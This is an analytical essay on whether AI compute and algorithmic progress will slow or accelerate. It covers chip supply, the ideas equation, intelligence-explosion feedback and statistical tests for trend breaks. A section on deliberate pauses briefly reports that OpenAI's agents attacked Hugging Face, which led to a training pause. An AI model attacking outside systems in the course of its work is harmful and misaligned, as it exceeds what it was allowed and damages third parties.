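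Data-centre growth in North America shows some signs of strain. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate by CBRE, a property company, that capacity under construction in the main markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts during 2025. The capacity of newly announced projects in the United States also fell, from 49 gigawatts in the third quarter to 25 in the fourth. I wouldn't put much weight on either figure, because the CBRE count covers data centres of every kind and only the main markets, and the fall in announcements followed an exceptionally high third quarter.

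Chip supply is a more direct limit. An AI chip needs processor circuits made on the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could still take processor capacity from makers of phones and other devices, but there is almost no packaging or memory left to take, so further growth depends on how fast manufacturers expand production of both.

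Manufacturers are expanding unevenly. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports a projection that the packaging shortfall at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, will shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by year-end. Memory has become a tighter constraint than packaging.

Growth in the worldwide supply of new computing capacity has already slowed, mostly because the surge of 2023 ended. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about 6x a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and the data predate any recorded sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

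Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the worldwide total grew 3x a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to keep growing this way. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x would double their share in about two and a half years and have about 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's.

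Growth in the largest single site is another reason to doubt an immediate slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems in an earlier dataset. The seven-month estimate rests on only ten records, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates, the annual growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x.

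Epoch AI also expects a pause in single-site growth, with no site much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return toward the trend as new sites open, including Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI lists at the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2028. The fitted line gives about 5 million for that date, so the largest site would still be somewhat below the trend. More importantly, single-site capacity growth of 3.3x a year is too slow to sustain the 5x trend in training compute. Lengthening runs by 1.4x a year would bring the combined growth to 4.6x. Without longer runs, developers would need another source of growth, such as linking several sites.

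Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, examined these limits and found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade if developers invested hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest run would need to grow only about 3x a year to reach that size by the end of 2030, starting from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 in July 2025. At 4x a year it would reach about 10^30 FLOP, five times the size the analysis found feasible, and at 5x about 3.5 × 10^30. The analysis doesn't rule out runs that large, but it supports continued rapid growth more than it supports growth at the current rate.

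### Why algorithmic progress could slow too

Economists often assume that new ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, which can include researchers and the compute they use for experiments. With a suitable choice of units, the growth rate of efficiency is

g_A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly further gains become harder. Both are positive. Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = λ ln R − β ln A. Differentiating with respect to time then gives

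d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_R − βg_A,

where g_R is the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so

g_A = (λ/β) g_R.

If efficiency grows faster than this rate, its growth slows, because ideas become harder to find more quickly than research can compensate, and if it grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. Efficiency therefore settles into constant growth only if research input grows exponentially.

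*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if research input grew 3x a year, efficiency would grow about 2.8x a year. If research input stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. With β = 1, for example, efficiency growth of 3x a year would fall to 1.7x after one year and 1.3x after three.

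A steady record of algorithmic progress is therefore weaker evidence that progress will continue than it looks. If companies have been increasing their research input at a steady rate, the equation predicts steady progress for as long as they do so, but it does not predict the same progress once research budgets or compute for experiments grow more slowly. AI systems that do research could also increase the input, and this possibility is central to the case for faster growth.

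### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues use the ideas equation to estimate what slower compute growth would do to the time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on effective compute and that compute for experiments is the only research input. If this compute and training compute both grow at rate g, then

g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g.

Here ε is the percentage increase in the horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of better algorithms. Both compute and the horizon grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are rates on a log scale, so halving compute growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year.

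Two trends can both be steady without one causing the other, and staff numbers and revenue also grew. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested whether ε is constant among models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For each family and benchmark, they plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. If ε is constant, the points should lie on straight lines with the same slope.

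A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Some of the remaining error arose because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, so the models did not all use their compute equally well. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the slope explained 94.9%. The estimated ε was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

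The points still levelled off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. Many of the time horizons were also estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

A larger gap in the test is that comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether less compute for experiments would slow the discovery of better ones. With λ/β at 0.95, algorithms account for almost half of the horizon's growth. If they kept improving at the old rate, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, if the number of researchers kept growing at its recent rate, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, close to the original result. But it still assumes, without direct evidence, that experiments need compute.

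Whitfill and colleagues based their projections on OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025. These imply that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slow. In this scenario, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than if the past trend had continued. Delays are longer for harder milestones because systems reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

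The projections become more pessimistic if the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Allowing ε to fall as compute rises lengthens the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The baseline dates assume that the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, so a faster trend would bring all the dates forward. If the horizon grew faster without a matching increase in compute growth, that would cast doubt on the claim that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

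### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down by choice. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in training of OpenAI's latest models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These decisions did not hold OpenAI back for long, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

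A two-week pause would barely show up in the data. If training compute grows 5x a year, the delay lowers compute at any later date by about 6%, far less than the error in most estimates of a model's compute. A one-year halt would lower it by a factor of five, although growth could then resume at the old rate. Repeated pauses or a legal limit on training could lower the growth rate itself. The compute trends that forecasters extrapolate come mostly from years without such pauses, so even a perfect fit to those years would not show how likely a long pause is.

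## The case that growth will speed up

In the ideas equation, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β), companies raise the research input R by hiring people and adding compute. If AI systems do the research, R also depends on A, the efficiency of the algorithms they run on. Better algorithms then lead to more research, which improves the algorithms further. People who expect faster growth think this feedback can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

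### The threshold for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R is then proportional to A, and with suitable units

g_A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

If λ/β is greater than one, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. If it is less than one, efficiency keeps improving but at a falling rate, because each gain adds less research than the next gain requires. The growth rate stays constant only if λ/β is exactly one.

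The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that even fully automating research might not cause one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without additional compute or staff.

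The table shows efficiency growth on three paths that all start at 3x a year. The path with λ/β = 1.25 uses λ = 1 and β = 0.8, and the path with λ/β = 0.8 uses λ = 0.8 and β = 1.

| Years after AI takes over research | λ/β = 1.25 | λ/β = 0.8 | λ/β = 1.25, with a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | 3x | 3x |
| 1 | 4.1x | 2.5x | 2.1x |
| 2 | 7.1x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 3 | 25x | 1.9x | 1.5x |
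| 4 | about 8,700x | 1.8x | 1.4x |

With λ/β = 1.25, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years, which no physical quantity does. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before then, but they say nobody knows at what point. The accelerating and slowing paths are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, efficiency has improved by 3.5x on the accelerating path and 2.7x on the slowing one, and after three years by about 220x and 13x.

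### What a compute bottleneck does

The table's last column drops the assumption that research needs nothing but AI labour. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which we can call E. A simple way to combine the two is

R = A^s · E^(1−s),

where s measures how much research depends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, s equals the share of research spending that goes to that labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, which makes s one-third. If E stays fixed, growth accelerates only when λ/β exceeds three. The central estimates that Tadepalli lists run from 0.83 to 1.89, although one source gives a range of 1 to 4.

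In the formula, AI labour can still make up for some of the missing experiments. If it couldn't, growth would speed up only until compute ran short. If that happened one year into the accelerating path, growth would climb from 3x to 4.1x, then fall to 1.9x a year later.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other and above one when it can do so fairly easily. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and about zero when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models. The data are therefore consistent with labour replacing compute fairly easily or hardly at all, depending on whether researchers can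 learn what they need from small experiments.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck. If new algorithms save compute mainly in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, automated researchers with a fixed training budget would soon stop benefiting from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck might be avoidable, because companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs as a result of their runs growing, and researchers with fixed compute would look for a different kind.

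Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, added that better training data might also avoid this bottleneck. Even so, he thought an explosion was less likely than he had before, though not impossible.

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed either, because more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but this assumes that slow progress in human-only tasks can't hold back total output. If it can, growth explodes only when automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

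### How forecasters relax constant rates

Tom Davidson built one of the first formal models of this process in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his model, progress speeds up gradually as AI takes over more research tasks, with no fixed starting date. The pace depends partly on how far AI can make up for the tasks that still need people. Davidson set this quantity, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.67. The value rests on indirect evidence about AI research because, according to Tadepalli, it draws on estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy.

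In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) derive an acceleration in total research effort while holding the growth rates of AI inputs constant. They estimate that human research effort grows less than 5% a year and that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth hardly affects the total while AI supplies a tiny part of it, but the total's growth rate jumps once AI's contribution rivals the human one.

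Suppose AI effort starts at 1% of human effort and grows 25x a year, while human effort grows 4% a year. Combined effort grows 1.3x in the first year, 5.7x in the second and 21x in the third, even though both growth rates stay constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their evidence for the growth of AI labour is itself an extrapolation. They multiply 4.5x a year for training compute by 3x for algorithms and a further 3x for improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. The last figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. They also add AI and human labour together as if enough of one could always replace the other. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who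 led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons.

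A later 2026 update by the AI Futures Project relies less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, the forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result is sensitive to current uplift, which nobody has measured well. If it is only 1.2x, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimates uplift, reaching 20x takes 33 months.

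The doubling time is based largely on what Anthropic's employees say about their own work. In two surveys seven months apart, their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further. However, the 1.25x is a median among heavy users and the 4x is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from comparing different people and different averages.

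In the AI Futures Project's full model, growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up, gradually at first and much more once AI can do all the coding, while growth in compute and human labour slows over time. Two of the 2026 revisions reduce the forecast acceleration. The group now counts AI's contribution to current progress when it calibrates the model, because leaving it out had made later progress too fast. It also simulates the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm doesn't improve AI abilities until someone trains an AI model with it.

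Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because all three forecasts use the same model of effective compute, with parameters chosen by the same people. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without pausing.

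### Evidence from AI companies

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems are doing a growing share of development work but cannot yet build their successors alone. The company reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

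In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. To measure this, it sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Despite the reported rise in AI-led work, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speedup in progress that it can attribute to AI.

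OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows OpenAI's demand for AI coders, but not how much research they produce. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Outside measurements show a smaller effect. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. The share of contributor-days with work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2% to 8% in a year. Even these estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built it differently.

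METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with human contributors. Cunningham and colleagues say that the agents found cheap improvements quickly but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human labour diminished much less. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

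Cunningham and colleagues turn these scattered figures into a test. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency).

The return to research is λ/β, which they estimate at 1 because efficiency and research input have both grown about 3x a year. For the last term, they use 6.5 ECI points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

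Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. If uplift rose from none (1x) to 4x over that period, each point multiplied it by about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, although they think the 4x figure is probably too high and the effect of each point is probably rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research input still grows 3x, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But if the true uplift is 2x rather than 4x, each point adds only about 4%, too little even for the lower threshold. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

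In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli separates two ways AI progress contributes to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people must still do the remaining tasks, which limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the return on both exceeds one.

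Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a log scale, so the return is 1.07. For capability, he uses the growth of time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, which together imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting return is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle to growth speeding up.

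When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result relies on four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 1.1x to 3.2x a year, and better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty most. His model leaves out compute for experiments. Including it raises growth in research input to about 1.15 on the same scale and lowers the return on efficiency to 0.8.

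### Why a steady past says little

Algorithmic efficiency can grow at a constant rate whether λ/β is above or below one. When research input grows steadily, the log growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of research input. If efficiency grew 3x a year and research input grew 2.4x, λ/β would be 1.25. If research input grew 3.9x, it would be 0.8. Efficiency follows the same straight line on a log scale in both cases, but once AI took over the research, growth would speed up in the first case and slow down in the second.

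Past data also include very little AI-led research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of uplift in early 2025 were not clearly above zero, so AI-led research can hardly explain the faster rise in capability scores that began in 2024. This means past data can't contradict the feedback argument, but extrapolators can fairly reply that the data don't support it either. If the argument is right, growth will speed up as AI does more of the research, though the effect should be small at first.

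If AI did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, and people moved to the other 74%, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work for the pace to double. Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling is therefore to be expected at this stage, whether λ/β is above or below one.

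## How to test whether a growth rate has been constant

Anyone who extrapolates a past growth rate assumes that the rate was constant. Statistical tests can check this assumption by comparing a straight line on a log scale with a line that bends or jumps, and measuring whether the second fits the data better than chance would explain. Most of these tests come from economics, where researchers use them to date changes in the growth of output and productivity.

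### Plotting the residuals

The first step is to fit the line log C = a + bt by least squares, which means choosing a and b to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. C can be training compute or any other series that grows by multiplication. The residual of a model released at date tᵢ is its distance above or below the line:

eᵢ = log Cᵢ − (a + btᵢ).

If the growth rate was constant, a plot of the residuals against release date shows an even scatter around zero. A slowdown produces an arch, and a speed-up produces a U. If the level jumped once, the residuals drift down, jump up and drift down again. The plot also reveals problems that would interfere with the later tests, such as outliers, a spread that changes over time, or long runs of residuals on the same side of zero.

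This step has no numerical decision rule, and large changes are easy to miss by eye. Suppose growth fell from 5x to 2x a year halfway through an eight-year series. The best-fitting straight line would be up to 0.4 orders of magnitude too low in the middle and up to 0.4 too high at the ends. If models typically lie 0.5 orders of magnitude from the trend, that scatter can hide the arch-shaped pattern.

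### A break at a known date

Sometimes a researcher has a reason to suspect a particular date before looking at the series, such as the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Chow test covers this case. It adds a kink at that date, T:

log C = a + bt + d × max(0, t − T) + error.

The slope is b before T and b + d afterwards, so a constant rate means d = 0. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the test statistic, which measures how much the kink reduces the squared errors:

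F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] ÷ [S₁ / (n − m)].

S₀ is the sum of squared residuals from the straight line, and S₁ is the sum from the kinked one. The kink adds k coefficients (here one), the kinked line has m coefficients in total (here three), and n is the number of models. With 40 models, a researcher rejects a constant rate at the 5% level if F exceeds 4.1. When the kink adds only one coefficient, F is the square of the ratio of d to its standard error, so the researcher rejects a constant rate if d is more than about two standard errors from zero.

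The level may also have jumped at T. In *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, Kejriwal and Lopez (2010) warn that a joint test of the level and the slope is likely to indicate unstable growth even when only the level changed. To test the growth rate alone, a researcher should allow the level to jump in both fits and test only d.

The F test assumes that the scatter is the same before and after the break. Hansen prefers the Wald test, which drops this assumption. For a slope, it fits separate lines to the two periods and computes

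W = (b₂ − b₁)² / (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the squared standard errors of the two slopes. In large samples, a W above 3.84 rejects a constant rate at the 5% level.

### Searching for an unknown date

Researchers often have no break date in mind, so they calculate F at every plausible date and keep the largest value, known as sup F. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems judge research experiments, tries every release date that leaves at least three models on each side and places the break where F is largest.

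After such a search, the ordinary cut-off produces too many false alarms. If the rate is constant, a test at one fixed date has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent, because they share most of their data, but the chance is still far above 5%. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains that the usual theory behind chi-squared p-values does not apply here, because the break date is a parameter that exists only if the rate changed.

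Andrews calculated new cut-offs by simulation and later published a corrected table (Andrews 2003). In that table, the 5% cut-off rises from 3.8 for a fixed midpoint to 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the data when one coefficient is tested, and from 6.0 to 11.72 when two are tested. Even the 10% cut-off for one coefficient is 7.12 for the same search, so a researcher who searches and then applies the ordinary 5% cut-off of 3.84 will find false breaks much more than 10% of the time. Epoch AI's analysis of training compute has this problem because it reports ordinary chi-squared p-values for break dates found by searching.

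Even the corrected table is only a rough guide for trends. Andrews assumed that the explanatory variables behave the same way over time, but in a trend line the explanatory variable is the date, which keeps rising. Hansen adds that sup tests reject the hypothesis of no break far too often in small samples. The usual remedy is to simulate at least 1,000 series with no break, using the real dates, and repeat the whole search on each. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose largest statistic is at least as large as the real one.

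In Hansen's example from United States GDP, the largest statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1% cut-off of 26.72 for seven coefficients, with a p-value of 0.008. Simulation raised the p-value to 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. If the scatter in the data varies over time, the scatter in the artificial series should vary in the same way. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, recommend a "wild" bootstrap for this, which builds each artificial error from that observation's own residual.

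The best estimate of the break date is the one that minimises S₁. A sharp minimum suggests a distinct break, and a flat one suggests a weak break or none. Different methods of putting an interval around the date can give very different results. Hansen's best estimate for GDP growth was late 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which excluded the estimate.

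Uncertainty about the break date adds to uncertainty about the growth rate. TasteVal found that its main measure had doubled every 3.0 months since the break, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Treating the break date as known made the interval about a quarter narrower, at 2.3 to 4.8 months. The minimum of three models on each side of the break is also very low, because a line fitted to three points tends to pass close to all of them.

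Tests that search for a break date are weakest near the end of the series, where forecasters most need them. Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the data out of the search, which excludes the latest 14 months of an evenly spaced eight-year series. For changes near the end, he describes a test by Andrews that compares the latest few residuals with every earlier run of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier runs that departed at least as far from the trend, and a value below 0.05 suggests a recent change. With 35 earlier models and five recent ones, there are only 31 earlier runs, so the p-value can change only in steps of about 0.03.

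### Several breaks

A series can break more than once. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed methods for estimating the number of breaks and their dates. With two breaks at T₁ and T₂, the equation becomes

log C = a + bt + d₁ × max(0, t − T₁) + d₂ × max(0, t − T₂) + error.

In the sequential version, a researcher first tests for a single break. If the test rejects a constant rate, the researcher splits the series at the break and repeats the test on each part until none shows another break. Forecasters mainly need the latest growth rate, so Hansen suggests that they keep splitting only the later part.

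This procedure can stop too soon. If growth slows and then recovers, a trend with one break may fit barely better than a straight line, so the first test finds no break. Kejriwal and Lopez therefore report the test of two breaks against one regardless of the first test's result. They allow at most two breaks in 137 years of annual data, because each additional break leaves fewer observations to test. A series of 40 AI models can hardly support more than one break.

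### Comparing curves by BIC

Growth can change in ways other than a kink. Epoch AI compared four shapes:

- Simple exponential: log C = a + bt.
- Kinked exponential: log C = a + bt + d × max(0, t − T).
- Discontinuous exponential: the same as the kinked one, plus a jump j after T.
- Hyperbolic: in its usual form, log C = a − c × log(t* − t), which reaches infinity at date t*.

The discontinuous curve can never fit worse than the simple one, because setting j and d to zero turns it into the simple one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), for example, compares models by their errors on the data used to fit them, and acknowledges that the comparison with METR's simpler curve is "not rigorous" because its own model has more parameters.

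The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n).

S is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest BIC is the preferred one. By a common convention, a BIC difference below 2 is negligible and one above 10 is very strong evidence.

With 40 models, BIC adds a penalty of ln 40, or 3.7 points, for each parameter. A kink whose date is chosen by search adds two parameters, the change in slope d and the date T, so it lowers BIC only if it reduces the squared errors by at least 17%. A researcher who forgets to count T would accept a kink after a reduction of 9%. That reduction gives an F of about 3.6, which is not significant at the 5% level even for a date fixed in advance.

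### Bootstrapping and forecasts on later data

A bootstrap shows how precisely the data determine the slope and the break date. A researcher draws n models at random from the list of n, allowing repeats, and refits the curve, including any search for the break. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the results forms a 90% interval. If the break date T was fixed in advance and the interval for the change in slope d excludes zero, the growth rate probably changed.

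This rule fails after a search because the resamples contain any accidental bend in the original data, and the search repeatedly finds it. For the same reason, the share of resamples in which a kink fits better than a straight line is not the probability that a break occurred. A valid p-value can be calculated from data simulated from a straight line instead of from the bootstrap, which describes the uncertainty in an estimate.

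Another approach is to test a curve's predictions on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI's compute analysis used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the AI models into ten groups and predicts each group from the other nine. This penalises overfitting, but later models help predict earlier ones, so it tests interpolation more than forecasting.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used an expanding window, which is closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the early data, predicted the later data, added one more observation and repeated the process. The score is the root mean square error:

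RMSE = √[average of (actual − forecast)²].

Epoch AI selects the curve with the lowest average error. It chose a six-month forecast horizon in advance, so it could not pick one that favoured a preferred curve. It also repeated the comparison with observations removed one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, and kept any other curve that beat the overall best one in at least 5% of these checks. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique and not a formal test, because forecasts from overlapping windows share most of their data and often have the same errors.

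An expanding window also reacts slowly to a real change. A kinked curve can't predict a new growth rate until enough models are released after the break to estimate it, so a recent change may increase every curve's prediction error equally.

### Random walks that look like broken trends

Most of these methods assume that shocks fade, but in Farmer and Lafond's random walk they last. If shocks last, a few unusually good years look like a period of faster growth, even if the underlying rate never changed. Kejriwal and Lopez describe a random walk as the extreme case of a broken trend, with a new break in every period.

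Search methods can easily find false breaks in a random walk. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that a search can wrongly place a break near the middle of a random walk that has none. BIC does not solve the problem. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) found that it selects too many breaks when the series is a random walk.

Suppose the yearly shocks to growth have a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. Average growth over four years then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4, or 0.1, and the difference between two four-year averages has a standard deviation of 0.14. A fall from 5x to 3.6x a year is about that size, so it could easily happen by chance. Collecting more models from the same eight years would not reduce this uncertainty much, because they would all reflect the same eight yearly shocks.

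The opposite mistake is to take a trend with one break for a random walk (or "unit root"). Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that if a series stays close to such a trend, standard tests can't reject a random walk, however long the series is. When he allowed for the crash of 1929 and the slowdown after 1973, he rejected the random walk for most of the American economic series he studied. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to his taking the two break dates as given.

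A test for a break therefore depends on whether the errors form a random walk, and a test for a random walk depends on whether the trend has a break. To get out of this circle, a researcher can describe the errors by

uₜ = αuₜ₋₁ + vₜ,

where vₜ is new noise. If α is 1, shocks are permanent, and if it is between 0 and 1, they fade. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* builds on a method by Perron and Yabu that estimates α, treats it as exactly 1 when the estimate is close to 1, and tests for a break after removing the dependence. The test then has nearly the same rate of false alarms in both cases.

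These tests need observations at regular intervals, so a researcher would have to convert the AI data, for example into the record at the end of each quarter. About ten years of data is also unlikely to give a conclusive result. Kejriwal and Lopez studied GDP per person in 19 countries from 1870 to 2006, allowing for breaks, and still found no evidence against a random walk.

### How large a change the data could reveal

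A test that finds no break is informative only if it would probably have detected one that existed. A hypothetical test might use 40 independent models spread evenly over eight years, with a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude and a possible break at the midpoint, whose date is known in advance.

Each half contains 20 models over four years. Dates spread evenly over four years have a variance of 4²/12, or 1.33, so the squared distances of the 20 dates from their average sum to 26.7. The standard error of each slope is 0.5/√26.7, or 0.097 orders of magnitude a year. The two slopes are independent, so the standard error of their difference is 0.097 × √2, or 0.137.

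The equation for a continuous kink gives the same answer by a different route. For n models spread evenly over L years with scatter σ and a break at the midpoint,

SE(d) = σ × √192 / (L × √n).

With σ = 0.5, L = 8 and n = 40, this is 6.93/50.6, which is again 0.137.

A two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the margin that keeps the chance of an estimate falling below the cut-off to 20%. Growth would have to fall from 0.70 orders of magnitude a year (5x) to 0.32 (about 2.1x) for the test to detect the slowdown this reliably.

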